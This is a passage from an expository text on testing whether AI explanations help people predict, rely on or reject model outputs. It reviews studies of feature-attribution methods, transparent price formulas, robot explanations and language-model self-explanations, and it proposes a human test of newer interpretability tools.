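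These results are weaker than they look. Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers in two ways, which gave 20 comparisons, and at their significance threshold about one would be positive by chance. They also had no control group that saw an uninformative explanation, so they could not rule out an effect of practice. That effect was probably small, because accuracy hardly changed with several of the other explanations.

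The students' ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings and accuracy may be weakly connected, but not strongly enough for ratings to replace a test.

In one example, the model judged a review that called a film "bittersweet" to be positive, but judged it negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and two other words were also changed. The Anchor method, which looks for a condition that is enough to produce the model's answer, had given the single word "bittersweet" as its explanation. Students could not tell from this what the model would do without the word. With explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 responses were right.

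### Predicting, relying and rejecting

Someone who can predict a model may still use it badly. A user also needs to rely on the model when it is right and reject its answer when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two invented users see its answers and decide whether to accept them:

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Final answers correct |
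|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Ben | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |

Ana and Ben have the same final score, but Ana never notices a mistake, while Ben catches half of them and rejects ten good answers. This difference would matter a great deal if a missed mistake could injure a patient. A test should therefore report reliance and rejection separately, as well as how well people predict the model.

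Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all three in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others, and only some participants could see how it worked. For all but one of the test apartments, every version gave the same rounded price, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the formula.

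For each apartment, participants first guessed what the formula would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, people who could see the two-fact formula guessed its predictions most accurately. However, they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-fact formula with its workings hidden. On ordinary apartments, people in every group would have done better on average by accepting the formula's price than by adjusting it.

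The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see this rule stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

The visible numbers probably distracted people from the odd apartment. In another experiment, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected its mistakes better when they had made their own estimates before they saw it. Designers could flag unusual cases and ask users for their own judgement first.

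That experiment also used a more precise measure of reliance, called weight of advice. It equals |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ is their final one and m is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Someone who already agreed with the model would also end up close to its prediction, without having relied on it. Giving the model a simple, visible formula made no meaningful difference by this measure either.

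*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) links the illusion of explanatory depth both to relying on AI too much and to dismissing its output without good reason. An explanation that makes people more sceptical might help them catch mistakes but also lead them to reject good answers, and a test that measured only one of these effects would miss the other.

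### How experts and lay readers differ

Researchers often test explanations on colleagues, but people with technical training can read an explanation very differently from the intended audience. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and lava. The robots moved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each move, and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

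The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, and all three robots chose the move with the highest estimate. Participants didn't know this. They ranked the robots on confidence, intelligence, friendliness, how understandable they were and whether they deserved a second chance after failing.

The robot that gave reasons came first overall, but a separate program had generated those reasons to resemble what a person might say while making the same moves. The numbers that actually determined the moves came last. This shows why popularity is a poor measure of whether an explanation is faithful.

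Both groups read too much into the numbers, but for different reasons. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but judged it more intelligent. Many assumed they could use the numbers to find faults, even though they did not know what the numbers meant. The lay participants had no clear preference on intelligence, but on every other quality they preferred the robot that announced its moves. Some thought the robot with numbers was clever because they could not understand the numbers. Others liked the plain announcements because these confirmed that the robot was doing what it said it would do.

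Ehsan and colleagues measured people's impressions but didn't test their understanding. To do that, they could have paused the videos and asked where the robot would go next. The few students who worked out that the robot chose the highest number might have done well, while others who admired the numbers might have done no better than chance.

Technical training doesn't teach people to explain things to a lay audience. Most participants in the eye-disease experiment by Abba Omar and colleagues could use explanation software competently, but the researchers judged most of the participants' explanations largely incomprehensible to non-technical users. A writer should therefore recruit test readers from the intended audience.

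### Explanations from language models

Language models can explain their own answers fluently, so it is especially important to test whether people learn anything from the explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of the questions. The volunteers then saw GPT-4's explanations of its original answers and predicted again.

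Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the human results only weakly support this. The improvement is about 14 extra correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance, and without a control group, some of it could be due to practice. Confidence rose much more than the extra accuracy justifies.

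The volunteers' notes suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, which a volunteer could apply directly to a follow-up question about lunch at school. Another explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one, because the comparison sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's next answer.

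Researchers often use language models in place of human participants, but the two can give very different results. In Hong and Roth's larger tests, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

A model can also pass such a test without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations, some of which consisted of concepts found by sparse autoencoders. The explanations improved the predictions only slightly, and on several datasets the models scored above 70% when given only a description of the task.

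In one case, the classifier had to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons. One explanation associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the person being a dentist. On average, models given either kind of explanation did equally well. When the researchers replaced the names of the professions with labels such as "Class_1", the best explanation was one that revealed which profession each label stood for but contained no information about how the classifier worked.

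Training a model to explain itself may not ensure that its audience understands it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested such training on two open models, using five other language models as the audience. The explanations helped the weaker audience models predict the trained models' behaviour but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. People might react like either group, so only a test with people can show whether the explanations help them.

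### Testing the newest tools on non-specialists

None of these experiments gave non-specialists the output of a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or the Jacobian lens. Poché and colleagues came closest with their sparse autoencoder concepts, but their audience was language models. The results therefore don't show whether a lens reading helps a regulator or an ordinary user understand a model.

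Researchers could test understanding by recruiting people with no training in machine learning and showing them transcripts in which a model must choose, for example, whether to report that a tool has returned a wrong result. For each transcript, one group would get a plain account of the lens reading, a second would get an equally long general text about language models, and a third would get a reading from a different transcript, presented as if it belonged to this one. The third group is important because words such as "fake" and "threat" seem revealing even when they come from another transcript.

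Everyone would then predict what the model does in new transcripts and decide whether to accept its answers to factual questions, half of which it had answered wrongly. They would also rate their confidence, so that the researchers could see whether it rose without accuracy improving. Giving machine-learning specialists the same test would show whether the readings help only people who already know how the lens works. The same measures would suit a model that acts as a tutor, because Kim and colleagues want to judge such a tutor by how well its learners understand.

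If people with the wrong interpretation predicted the model's behaviour as well as people with the right one, neither group would have learned anything about the model from the lens, even if they found it interesting.
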